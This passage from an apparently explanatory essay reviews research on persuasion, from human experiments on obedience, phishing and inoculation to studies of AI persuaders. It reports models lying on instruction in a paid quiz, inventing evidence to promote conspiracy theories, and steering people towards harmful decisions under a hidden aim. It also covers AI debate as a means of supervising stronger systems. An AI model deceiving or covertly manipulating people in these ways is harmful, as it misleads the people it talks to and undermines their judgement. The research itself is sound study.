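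In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar experiment with an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and let the nurses talk to colleagues as they normally would. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Together, the nurses' knowledge of the drug and their access to advice cut obedience from 95% to 11%, but we can't tell which mattered more because Rank and Jacobson changed both.

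Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s isolate the effect of having an ally more clearly. He asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, a question that almost everyone gets right when alone. When several accomplices unanimously gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with them about a third of the time. When one other person in the group answered correctly, participants made only about a quarter as many of these errors. The errors returned if that person later joined the majority, but rose much less if he just left the room.

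That last result is encouraging because it suggests that an honest friend's help can outlast the conversation. It also gives a manipulator a reason to discredit the friend instead of just keeping her away. But Asch's majority used no skill, and the participants had no reason to want the wrong answer. A persuader who offers something attractive may be harder to resist, even with a friend present.

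### Hurrying the target

In 2020, Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook tested how time pressure affects people's ability to judge whether news headlines are accurate. Participants first had seven seconds to answer while also remembering a pattern of dots. They then judged the same headline again with no time limit. With more time, they believed fewer false headlines but about as many true ones, so thinking longer improved their accuracy and didn't just make them more sceptical of headlines in general.

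Hurrying people helps a persuader with a bad case, such as a fraudster who sets a deadline, but someone with a good case usually gains by giving them time. In 1976 Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock played students a recorded argument for raising or cutting tuition fees, and distracted some of them while they listened. Distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less persuasive because, like hurry, it gave the students less opportunity to notice an argument's flaws or merits.

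A brilliant persuader might not need to rush anyone if he could make a bad case that still seemed sound after a week of scrutiny. But a week also gives the target time to call her brother or look up the company.

### Asking for a little first

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed. Of those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving, 76% accepted the large one, even though a different person asked. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small favour begin to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

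Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. Later results were much weaker. In a 1983 review, Arthur Beaman and his colleagues found that the average effect was small, and that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite one. A salesman who relied on the technique would often meet customers who thought one favour was enough.

Milgram's shocks rose in steps of 15 volts, and the Unification Church's workshops started with a couple of days and extended to three weeks. Both look like the same technique on a larger scale. Neither Milgram nor the church compared this with making the large request at once, so we don't know how much the small steps contributed. The church's steps also gave people repeated chances to leave, and 71% of the guests Galanter studied left at the first opportunity.

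### Borrowing a friend's name

Existing trust probably has the largest effect of any condition here that has been tested in a clean experiment. In a 2005 experiment, published in 2007, Tom Jagatic and his colleagues at Indiana University emailed students a link to a page that asked for their university password. When the email appeared to come from a friend, 72% entered it, compared with 16% when it appeared to come from a stranger at the university. The researchers had identified the students' friends from public pages on social networks.

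The researchers had copied some names from a website and forged the sender's address. They had not earned the students' trust or said anything clever. As with the fake doctor, the students checked the source and it seemed genuine. Philby's colleagues at MI6 had a harder version of this problem, because the man deceiving them really was their friend.

This method raised the success rate from 16% to 72% with little effort, but it works best for small requests that friends commonly make. If the friend's email had asked for a student's life savings, the student would probably have called the friend to check.

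### Training people to resist

If so much depends on conditions, warning people about them might help. In the early 1960s, William McGuire proposed that people could build resistance to arguments much as they do to a virus. He first showed that arguments easily weakened beliefs people had never heard challenged, such as the belief that they should brush their teeth after every meal. People resisted better if they had already encountered a weak version of the attack along with a reply to it.

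Modern inoculation usually teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques, since nobody can prepare a reply to every false claim in advance. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and their colleagues published tests of short videos about techniques such as scapegoating, false choices and emotionally charged language. People who watched the videos recognised the techniques better. When the researchers ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, viewers were about 5% better than others at identifying the technique in a test question within a day of watching.

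Critics suspect that some of this training makes people distrust everything. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of online games that teach players the methods people use to spread false news. They found that players became more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling false headlines from true ones.

Suppose people believe 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones before playing, and 60% and 20% afterwards. They now fall for half as many false headlines. But if 950 of every 1,000 headlines they see are true, their total mistakes rise from 210 to 390, because they also reject twice as many true ones.

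Defenders of inoculation have responded with a 2025 meta-analysis led by Almog Simchon, whose co-authors include van der Linden. It applied the same kind of analysis to a larger set of experiments and found that inoculation did improve discernment, without making people generally more suspicious. The disagreement is partly about which games, videos and test headlines to include. Even on the favourable view, the benefits are modest, and the tests mostly ask people to rate headlines when they already know that some are misleading. People who can spot a tactic such as a false choice in these tests may still miss it in everyday life.

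The evidence from workplaces is more discouraging. In 2025 Grant Ho and colleagues reported a trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system with more than 19,500 employees. Over eight months they sent the staff ten simulated phishing emails, which imitate a trustworthy sender to get people to click on a link. Employees were randomly assigned to receive one of several kinds of training, or none, when they clicked. Trained employees failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. One reason is that in more than three-quarters of cases, people spent less than a minute on the training page.

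The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a message about updating their Outlook password, but more than 30% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. Even a 2% failure rate is enough for an attacker who needs only one employee's password, and more than half of the staff clicked on at least one link over the eight months.

### Declining to be argued into things

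Other people have a defence that requires no training. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described it in a 2013 essay, "Epistemic Learned Helplessness". As a young man he read the theories of Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit supposed near-collisions between planets, and found them convincing. He then read a rebuttal and was convinced by that, then read a reply to the rebuttal and was convinced again. Eventually he noticed that almost any competent argument about ancient history would persuade him, whether or not it was true. He decided to stop changing his mind in response to such arguments and to go along with the experts.

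Alexander thinks he could out-argue most people without much education on almost any subject, and that they would be sensible to reply that they couldn't explain why he was wrong but still didn't believe him. If someone can make an equally good case for either side, the quality of his case is no guide to the truth. Similarly, the woman who knew that the persuader would show her eight heads whichever coin he had couldn't learn from them which coin it was.

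Unusually, a wider gap in ability does not obviously weaken this defence, because the less able a target is to assess an argument, the more reason she has to ignore it. But the defence covers only arguments. A student who had resolved never to be argued into anything could still have typed her password into a page that a friend seemed to have sent. A persuader might also get around the defence by arranging for the experts a target relies on to agree with him, or by getting her to think she had worked out the conclusion herself.

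The policy also means ignoring correct arguments, and in formal terms the target loses more by ignoring a persuader when the gap in knowledge between them is larger. Alexander accepts this. He thinks most people should be slow to act on clever arguments, but that somebody has to take them seriously, or correct but surprising ideas would never spread.

The officials who did not act on Harry Markopolos's warnings about Madoff were in a similar position, because some of them could not assess his argument. But checking whether Madoff held the shares did not require understanding options.

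## Experiments that set AI persuaders against human ones

Most experiments with human persuaders change the situation and keep the persuader the same. Milgram's experimenter, for example, was just as capable when he gave orders by telephone as when he stood in the room. To find out how much the persuader's ability matters, researchers have to give persuaders of different ability the same task with the same kind of target. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are useful for this because a researcher can put one model into thousands of conversations and change only its speed, honesty or instructions.

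The first comparisons found little difference between AI and human persuaders. A 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang concluded that AI systems were on average no more persuasive than humans. Newer systems matched or beat crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. But crowd workers usually have no training in persuasion, and in many of these studies they earned nothing extra for persuading anyone.

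### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for stronger human opponents. In their first three experiments, each target rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations with persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told the targets which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The researchers instructed six AI models from four companies to persuade by giving information.

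The researchers found talented amateurs through a four-round tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 members of the public tried to persuade strangers in 9,475 conversations. The most persuasive advanced after each round, and about the top tenth could then compete against the AI systems. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

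The top four persuaders in each of these groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters and the tournament winners also earned a per-conversation bonus that rose with their success relative to the AI.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift over control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
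| Selected laypeople | 87 | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same, plus about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |

The AI systems beat the random laypeople by 8.2 points and the elite debaters by 4.6. (The lead over the debaters was 6.0 points when the researchers estimated the AI's effect separately for each experiment.)

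The coaching was unusually thorough. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had moved the target, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could easily have been chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

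The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately, because an average can hide a few exceptional persuaders. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI. These estimates are cautious, because each person held only about 8 to 25 conversations and the method pulls unusual scores towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's by more than the usual margin of error. If everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16. The study is therefore unlikely to have missed a human persuader who was far better than the AI.

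People within each group differed surprisingly little in persuasiveness. The researchers estimated the typical spread at about 0.7 of a point, so someone well above average might be only a point or two more persuasive than the rest of their group.

### How reliable the winners were

The AI had a large advantage over human persuaders, but 48% of initial opponents ended up supporting the policy, so a campaign that needed one particular opponent's support would have had slightly worse than even odds. Some of those who switched might have crossed the midpoint anyway, since people's answers can shift when they are asked the same question twice. Changing an anonymous answer about public policy also had no consequences for them.

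The AI's lead over human persuaders depended more on the target's prior opinion than on knowledge of the issue. The lead was 8.7 points among people who began fairly hostile to the policy and 3.7 points among those who already leaned towards it, though the second group had less room to become more supportive.

In the fourth experiment, targets talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had already raised more than £800,000 for the charity from over 22,000 donors. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

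The AI can fairly be called "three times as effective as professional fundraisers", but the difference was about 15 pence per person. The AI increased the share of people who gave anything by only six percentage points more than the fundraisers did, so much of its advantage came from larger gifts by people who would have given something anyway. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another £1 and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the fundraisers.

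The canvassers also had to use an unfamiliar medium, text, when many of their skills depend on speaking to people in person at their doors. Neither the canvassers nor the other human persuaders had an existing relationship with the target. The Indiana students' willingness to type their passwords for a supposed friend suggests how much such a relationship can matter, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people whom the target already trusts.

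### More facts in the same conversation

An elite debater's average reply was 54 words long and took about 95 seconds, while an AI's was 294 words long and arrived in under a second.

When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at about the same length and speed as the coached debaters, its lead over them fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points. The limited AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Targets rated its arguments weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them also fell, but only about half as much.

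Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, being an AI made no detectable difference. This is only a correlation between group averages, and the speed limit changed the length and timing of replies as well as the number of facts. Still, both results suggest that the AI's advantage comes mainly from how much information it can deliver in a given time.

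Several things could explain why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular person, or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The experiments can't separate these explanations. If the second explanation is right, a persuader doesn't need to work out which argument will succeed with a given person, because it can try all of them.

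The interface put human persuaders at somewhat of a disadvantage. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, so a debater with a file of good paragraphs might have done better outside the laboratory. The limit of 50 words a turn may also have disadvantaged the AI, which was still instructed to persuade through information when another approach might have worked better at that length.

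Facts also seem to matter in AI conversations about elections. Akbulut and colleagues describe experiments by Lin and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Poland, published in 2025, in which AI systems persuaded voters by giving them relevant facts and evidence. This seems to conflict with the canvassing experiment on immigration, where personal stories had an effect but arguments alone had no detectable one. In the contest with AI, human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. However, the doorstep arguments took about five minutes, and people who have signed up for a paid study may be more patient than people who have just answered the door.

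Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Whether targets thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes while also holding a conversation, though people may be quite good at checking claims in general.

### Persuading without reading the target

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI system persuades the way people often imagine a superhuman manipulator would, by finding out what each person believes and wants and then choosing words that will change those beliefs and desires. This is called planning with theory of mind, which is the ability to understand what other people believe and want.

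The experiment used a game with three policy proposals, each of which affected three things, such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development. The persuader knew all nine effects and wanted the target to choose, for example, proposal A. The target did not know four of the effects and initially preferred C. Learning two particular facts would lead the target to choose A, but learning all four would lead it to choose B. The persuader could therefore fail by revealing too little or too much.

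The first target was a computer program that always chose the best proposal given the information it had. It answered questions honestly but volunteered nothing. Persuaders could see what the target knew and wanted in one condition and had to ask in the other.

| Target | Persuader | Had to find out what the target knew and wanted | Could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly rational program | People | 29% | 22% |
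| Strictly rational program | OpenAI's o3 model | 6% | 65% |
| People playing a role | People | 34% | 35% |
| People playing a role | OpenAI's o3 model | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own views | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own views | OpenAI's o3 model | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 did very well when it could see the target's preferences but failed when it had to discover them. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts, including those that led the target to choose B. The same approach worked well on human targets. In the role-playing game, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or wishes less than once every two games, yet it won half the time.

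Moore and colleagues then worked out what the program would have chosen after reading the same role-playing conversations. Where persuaders had to find out what the target wanted, both people and o3 would have won only 2% of the time against it. Judged by the values they had been given, the human targets never chose worse than the program and chose better in 19% of games. They could volunteer what they were looking for, and they may have gone along with the persuader when two options seemed equally good, so some of the persuaders' wins against them probably came from cooperation rather than persuasion.

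The 94% success rate is the highest in any of these experiments, but it comes from only 18 games. The researchers excluded more than half of the games in that experiment, mostly because the target's first choice did not match the preferences he had given in a survey. The persuaders also asked for very little, only a choice among three hypothetical policies. And o3 dates from April 2025, so later models may not share its weakness at finding out what a target wants.

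Even so, the results suggest that an AI can be more persuasive than humans without understanding its targets better than they do. This weakens one reason for thinking that the AI's lead depends on general intelligence. A model that combined the same volume of facts with a good understanding of its target might do considerably better.

Studies so far conflict on whether giving a model information about its target makes it more persuasive. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier study led by Salvi found language models more likely than human persuaders to increase a target's agreement, and that the study also examined messages tailored to personal data. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones.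 But a large study of 19 models by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found only small effects from personalisation. These studies tailored their messages in different ways, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Wrong answers in a paid quiz

A person who changes his mind about public policy may be no worse off, so to measure harm, researchers need questions with right answers and a target who loses something by getting them wrong. Liu and colleagues paid people to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the persuader got secret instructions to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker followed their advice.

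| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the truth | Correct answers when the persuader argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude's good advice raised scores more than a human's did, and its bad advice lowered them more. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude recommended it and 35.4% of the time when a person did. These figures overstate the effect of deception, because people working alone chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time anyway. Of every 70 questions that people would have got right, Claude's bad advice made them miss about 15, or roughly one in five. Bad advice from a person made them miss about one in nine.

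The rules helped the deceivers by barring quiz takers from searching the web or consulting another AI, so the quiz takers could not check the advice the way the analyst checked Madoff's figures. But they had more warning than most victims of deception, because they knew that their partner's advice might not be helpful.

Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on. Its lead over human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, mainly because people stopped following its false advice. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their compliance with its later advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no similar fall with human persuaders. Epistemic vigilance predicts this pattern, but the researchers looked for it only after seeing the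 data, and other things may have changed during the quiz.

Claude lied on about half the questions because the experiment required it to. A persuader free to choose could give good advice for months and lie once, when it mattered most. A Ponzi scheme similarly pays investors reliably until it collapses. The decline over ten questions is therefore reassuring about persuaders who lie often, but much less so about those who wait for the right moment.

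A second experiment used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. Overall, it was not significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders from the first experiment, but it was better at deception, with 34.7% compliance against 28.2% on comparable questions. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the two groups of targets came from separate experiments.

Liu and colleagues suggest that confident language explains part of Claude's success. Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than the human persuaders did, and people who read more of these words complied more. In the policy conversations, however, the AI systems used fewer such words than people did and were still more persuasive. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where the target mostly wants to know whether her partner is sure of the answer, while presenting many facts may be more useful in an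 argument about policy.

### Instructions to manipulate

None of these contests was designed to compare fair persuasion with manipulation. The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues were, though they compared an AI model (Gemini 3 Pro) with information cards instead of human persuaders. Using more manipulative cues did not reliably make the model more successful. People were less likely to do what the model urged in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt only when a conversation is already going badly. But they suggest that some familiar kinds of emotional pressure put people off.

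The model's success also varied by subject. It did best when advising people how to divide an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, and worst when recommending food supplements. On supplements, the version that had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate strengthened people's existing leanings less than the cards did. The researchers suspect that safety training made the model repetitive on health questions. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. A success rate from one subject and country is therefore a poor guide to another, even for the same persuader.

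Some experiments have given an AI a hidden aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes work by Sabour and colleagues in which such systems steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when nobody told the AI which tactics to use.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories and out of them

If persuaders succeeded because they had the better case, it would be harder to persuade people of false claims than of true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

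The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had lost its safety training. Its arguments against the conspiracy theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and its arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points. The ordinary version of GPT-4o did about as well as this one in both directions. People who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger, and thought it had given them more new information, than people who heard the case against it.

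One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. His confidence rose to 99% after the AI gave him invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. Few people moved so far. In the first experiment, 7% moved 40 points or more towards a conspiracy theory, while 16% moved that far away from one. On average, the AI was no more persuasive when it argued against conspiracy theories than when it argued for them, but arguing against them more often produced the large changes needed to make someone a firm believer.

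The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. Its arguments against conspiracies worked about as well as before, but its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about one conversation in seven, it failed to argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it instead. The remaining effect came from true statements that gave a false impression, which a fact-checker who examined each statement separately would not catch. For instance, a persuader can mention that the government has lied before and leave out everything that counts against this theory. The man who showed only his eight heads used the same method.

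Newer models behaved very differently from one another. When the researchers let them invent evidence, three of them promoted conspiracies effectively:

| Model | Shift towards the conspiracy when told to promote it | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

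GPT-5.2 usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, so its result largely reflects its training and is almost no evidence of how persuasive it could be. The other three rows show no sign that more lying produces more belief, but three models are too few to rule it out.

The AIs changed what people believed more than what they were willing to say in public. The researchers asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, the share rose by about nine points, which was not quite statistically significant, and Gemini produced no clear change. People may be more careful when their reputation is involved. If so, a manipulator who needs his target to act openly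 on a new belief would have a harder job than we would expect from the belief scores.

Some participants were much easier to persuade than others. Those who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, in either direction, while those who used it often changed them less. More educated participants were slightly harder to persuade, but age and political views made no reliable difference. All the participants had chosen a theory they were unsure about, so the results do not show how well an AI would persuade a convinced sceptic.

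The corrections worked well. In the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy believed it 5.8 points less after the correction than they had at the start. But each correction came immediately, from another AI that went through the false claims one by one, and a real manipulator would try to prevent that conversation.

No one knows how long a planted belief would last without a correction, because it would be unethical to leave people misinformed for months to find out. More is known about how long people stay persuaded out of a false belief. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories over a two-month follow-up. In the policy experiments, most of the AI's effect had gone by the follow-up. But that follow-up came five to ten months after the conversation, so the two results may differ only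 because one team waited longer.

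## How success changes as the gap widens

The third step of the inference is that success keeps rising as the gap in ability grows. The contests between AI systems and people can't test this because each measured success at only one gap, the one that existed at the time. Language models come in many sizes, so researchers can compare weak, middling and strong persuaders. They can also keep the persuader the same and vary who judges its arguments.

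### Larger models

In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue about politics with 76,977 British adults, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. They measured a model's size by the computation used in its initial training, which depends on how many adjustable values the model has and how much text it learned from. By this measure the largest model, Grok-3, was about 64,000 times the size of the smallest, although outsiders estimated the figures for commercial models.

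Each tenfold increase in computation went with a gain of 1.59 percentage points in the average shift, with a margin of error from 1.07 to 2.13. If a new model uses k times as much computation as an old one, the fitted line predicts:

extra shift = 1.59 × log₁₀(k)

A model with 10 times the computation of the largest in the study would therefore gain 1.59 points, and one with 100 times would gain 3.19 (the extra hundredth comes from rounding). Doubling the computation adds about half a point. At that rate, a persuader that shifts people by 10 points would need about 25 tenfold increases in computation to shift them by 50.

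This looks like the slowing curve, in which each further gain requires a much larger gap, but the same data could also fit the steady curve. Computation is an input to a model, and general intelligence is only one of the results. If every tenfold increase in computation also raises intelligence by a fixed amount, then persuasion grows steadily with intelligence. The study shows that widening the gap by adding computation takes a great deal of it, but it can't show how much each extra unit of intelligence adds to persuasion.

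The trend was clearest among open models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, the estimated gain was only 0.32 points per tenfold increase in computation, and the margin of error included zero. Grok-3 used about 12 times as much computation as the March 2025 version of GPT-4o but shifted people's views by 9.05 points, compared with 11.76 for GPT-4o.

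An earlier experiment, described by Bocconi University, found even less benefit from size. Nearly 26,000 Americans took part, and 24 models wrote messages of about 200 words on political issues. A single message moved opinion by 5.77 points on average, about as much as a human-written one. According to the best-fitting curve, a model ten times larger than the biggest of the time would move opinion by less than one additional point. Once the researchers allowed for whether a message was coherent and on topic, size made no difference. The smallest models did badly because they rambled, and models that already write coherently and stay on topic have no room to improve in that respect.

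Persuaders have more room to improve in conversation than in a short message. In the 2025 study, conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by 41% for GPT-4o and by 52% for the larger GPT-4.5. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, but it had only three to five results for each, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

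### Training and instructions

Size turned out to be one of the less efficient ways to make a model persuasive. These are the gains that Hackenburg and colleagues measured or predicted:

| Change to the persuader | Gain in average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 times the computation (predicted) | 1.59 |
| 100 times the computation (predicted) | 3.19 |
| Newer company training of GPT-4o, at the same estimated size | 3.50 |
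| Picking the most promising of several replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies (company-trained models) | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about its target | 0.43 |
| Training on conversations that had worked before | 0.26 (could be chance) |

The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is as large as the fitted line would predict for a roughly 160-fold increase in computation. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so outsiders cannot tell which part of the training caused the gap.

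The researchers also tested a method of picking replies. They trained a second model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose one. With this method, a small open model with 8 billion parameters shifted opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6 and level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuader as effective as a leading company's, although the small model in this test relied on a much larger one at every turn.

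Persuaders instructed to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than those told only "Be as persuasive as you can." Those instructed to use deep canvassing, or to appeal to the target's moral values, were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

More persuasive versions were usually less accurate. Across the study, about 81% of claims were more accurate than not. That share was 62% for the newer GPT-4o when the researchers told it to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Picking the most promising replies lowered the accuracy of the open models' claims by about two percentage points.

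The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large open model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many relevant facts runs out of true ones and adds false ones. The target still ends up with more false beliefs, whether or not the falsehoods helped persuade them.

A persuader that combined the best model, training and instructions from the study would shift people by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

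### Why the next models may not follow the line

A trend line through past models predicts the next one only if whatever improved past models keeps improving new ones. This line measures a model's size by its initial training. If companies now get most of their improvements from later stages of training, new models could be much more persuasive than their size suggests, as the newer GPT-4o was.

Some evidence suggests that newer AI models are more persuasive. The AI systems that competed with debaters and canvassers in 2026 shifted agreement by about 14 points, while models instructed to use facts averaged 10.6 points in the 2025 study. The two studies used different issues and recruited people differently, so part of the increase may have nothing to do with the models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models were more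 persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas earlier research found older models about equal to them. Of the four models it compared on immigration and the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive and Grok 4 was the least.

A new skill could also break the trend. OpenAI's o3 seldom asked its targets what they knew or wanted, and it failed when persuading them depended on finding out. If most current models share this weakness, the trend line describes persuaders that talk well but learn little about their targets. We couldn't use it to predict how a model would perform once it overcame that weakness.

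Persuasion could also level off sooner than the line implies. The agreement scale stops at 100, so a person who starts at 80 can move up by only 20 points. People can also absorb only so much information at a time. If each claim kept adding 0.3 points, 40 extra points would take about 133 extra claims, or nearly 15 a minute in a nine-minute conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that the AI's advantage over expert humans came from delivering more information faster. That advantage must shrink once the target is reading as fast as she can. A persuader could spread the conversation over weeks, but the target would have to want to keep talking.

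### Why chess is different

People who expect a very capable persuader to win nearly every time often compare persuasion to chess. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If the stronger player's rating is d points higher, his expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as one and a draw as a half. With a 400-point lead, the second term in the brackets is one-tenth, so the expected score is 1 / 1.1, or about 91%. An 800-point lead gives 99%. If persuasion worked like this, a large enough lead would bring success with almost anyone, and the inference would be sound.

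But a weak chess player has to keep playing. She must move when it is her turn, each move is another chance to make a mistake, and if she refuses to move she loses on time. In most conversations, the target does best by refusing. A woman who hangs up on a salesman keeps her savings, however persuasive his next sentence would have been. Chess is also zero-sum, while a persuader and a target can both come away satisfied or both come away with nothing.

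The Elo formula also has no ceiling below 100%. This is an assumption that suits chess, and anyone who applies it to persuasion has assumed the very thing that needs proof. Suppose instead that persuasion followed the same curve but could never exceed 60%, the limit the prosecutor faced in the courtroom example:

| Rating lead | Expected score in chess | Success with a 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
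| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 200 | 76% | 46% |
| 400 | 91% | 55% |
| 800 | 99% | 59% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 60% |

In both columns, success rises quickly at first and then flattens, so tests at small leads alone would not show whether it levels off near 60% or 100%.

The comparison with chess is fairer when the target can't leave. A judge has to give a verdict, and an employee who checks an AI system's work has to approve or reject it. Refusing to decide may then do as much harm as deciding wrongly, and the more capable side can try to persuade them as many times as the rules allow.

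### One adviser or two

Researchers have studied this kind of target because companies may soon need people to supervise AI systems that understand the work better than their supervisors do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable systems should argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. Unlike an interactive proof, a debate does not require a claim that both sides can state mathematically. It is meant to help the judge catch lies they could not catch alone, by having an equally capable opponent point them out.

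Debate is usually compared with a single adviser, who argues for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others. Early results were mixed. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. In the same year, a team led by Zachary Kenton found weak effects or none when the judge could see everything. Some of the early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, rather than from better reasoning.

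Two later experiments used human judges, who gave an answer before and after hearing the arguments:

| Experiment | What judges heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | Two opposed advisers | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology (2026) | Two opposed advisers | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology (2026) | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

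The first experiment comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). The second comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026). Their judges chose between two statements on a subject they were unlikely to know well, such as whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported research. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general subject. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each spoke three times, in no more than 100 words.

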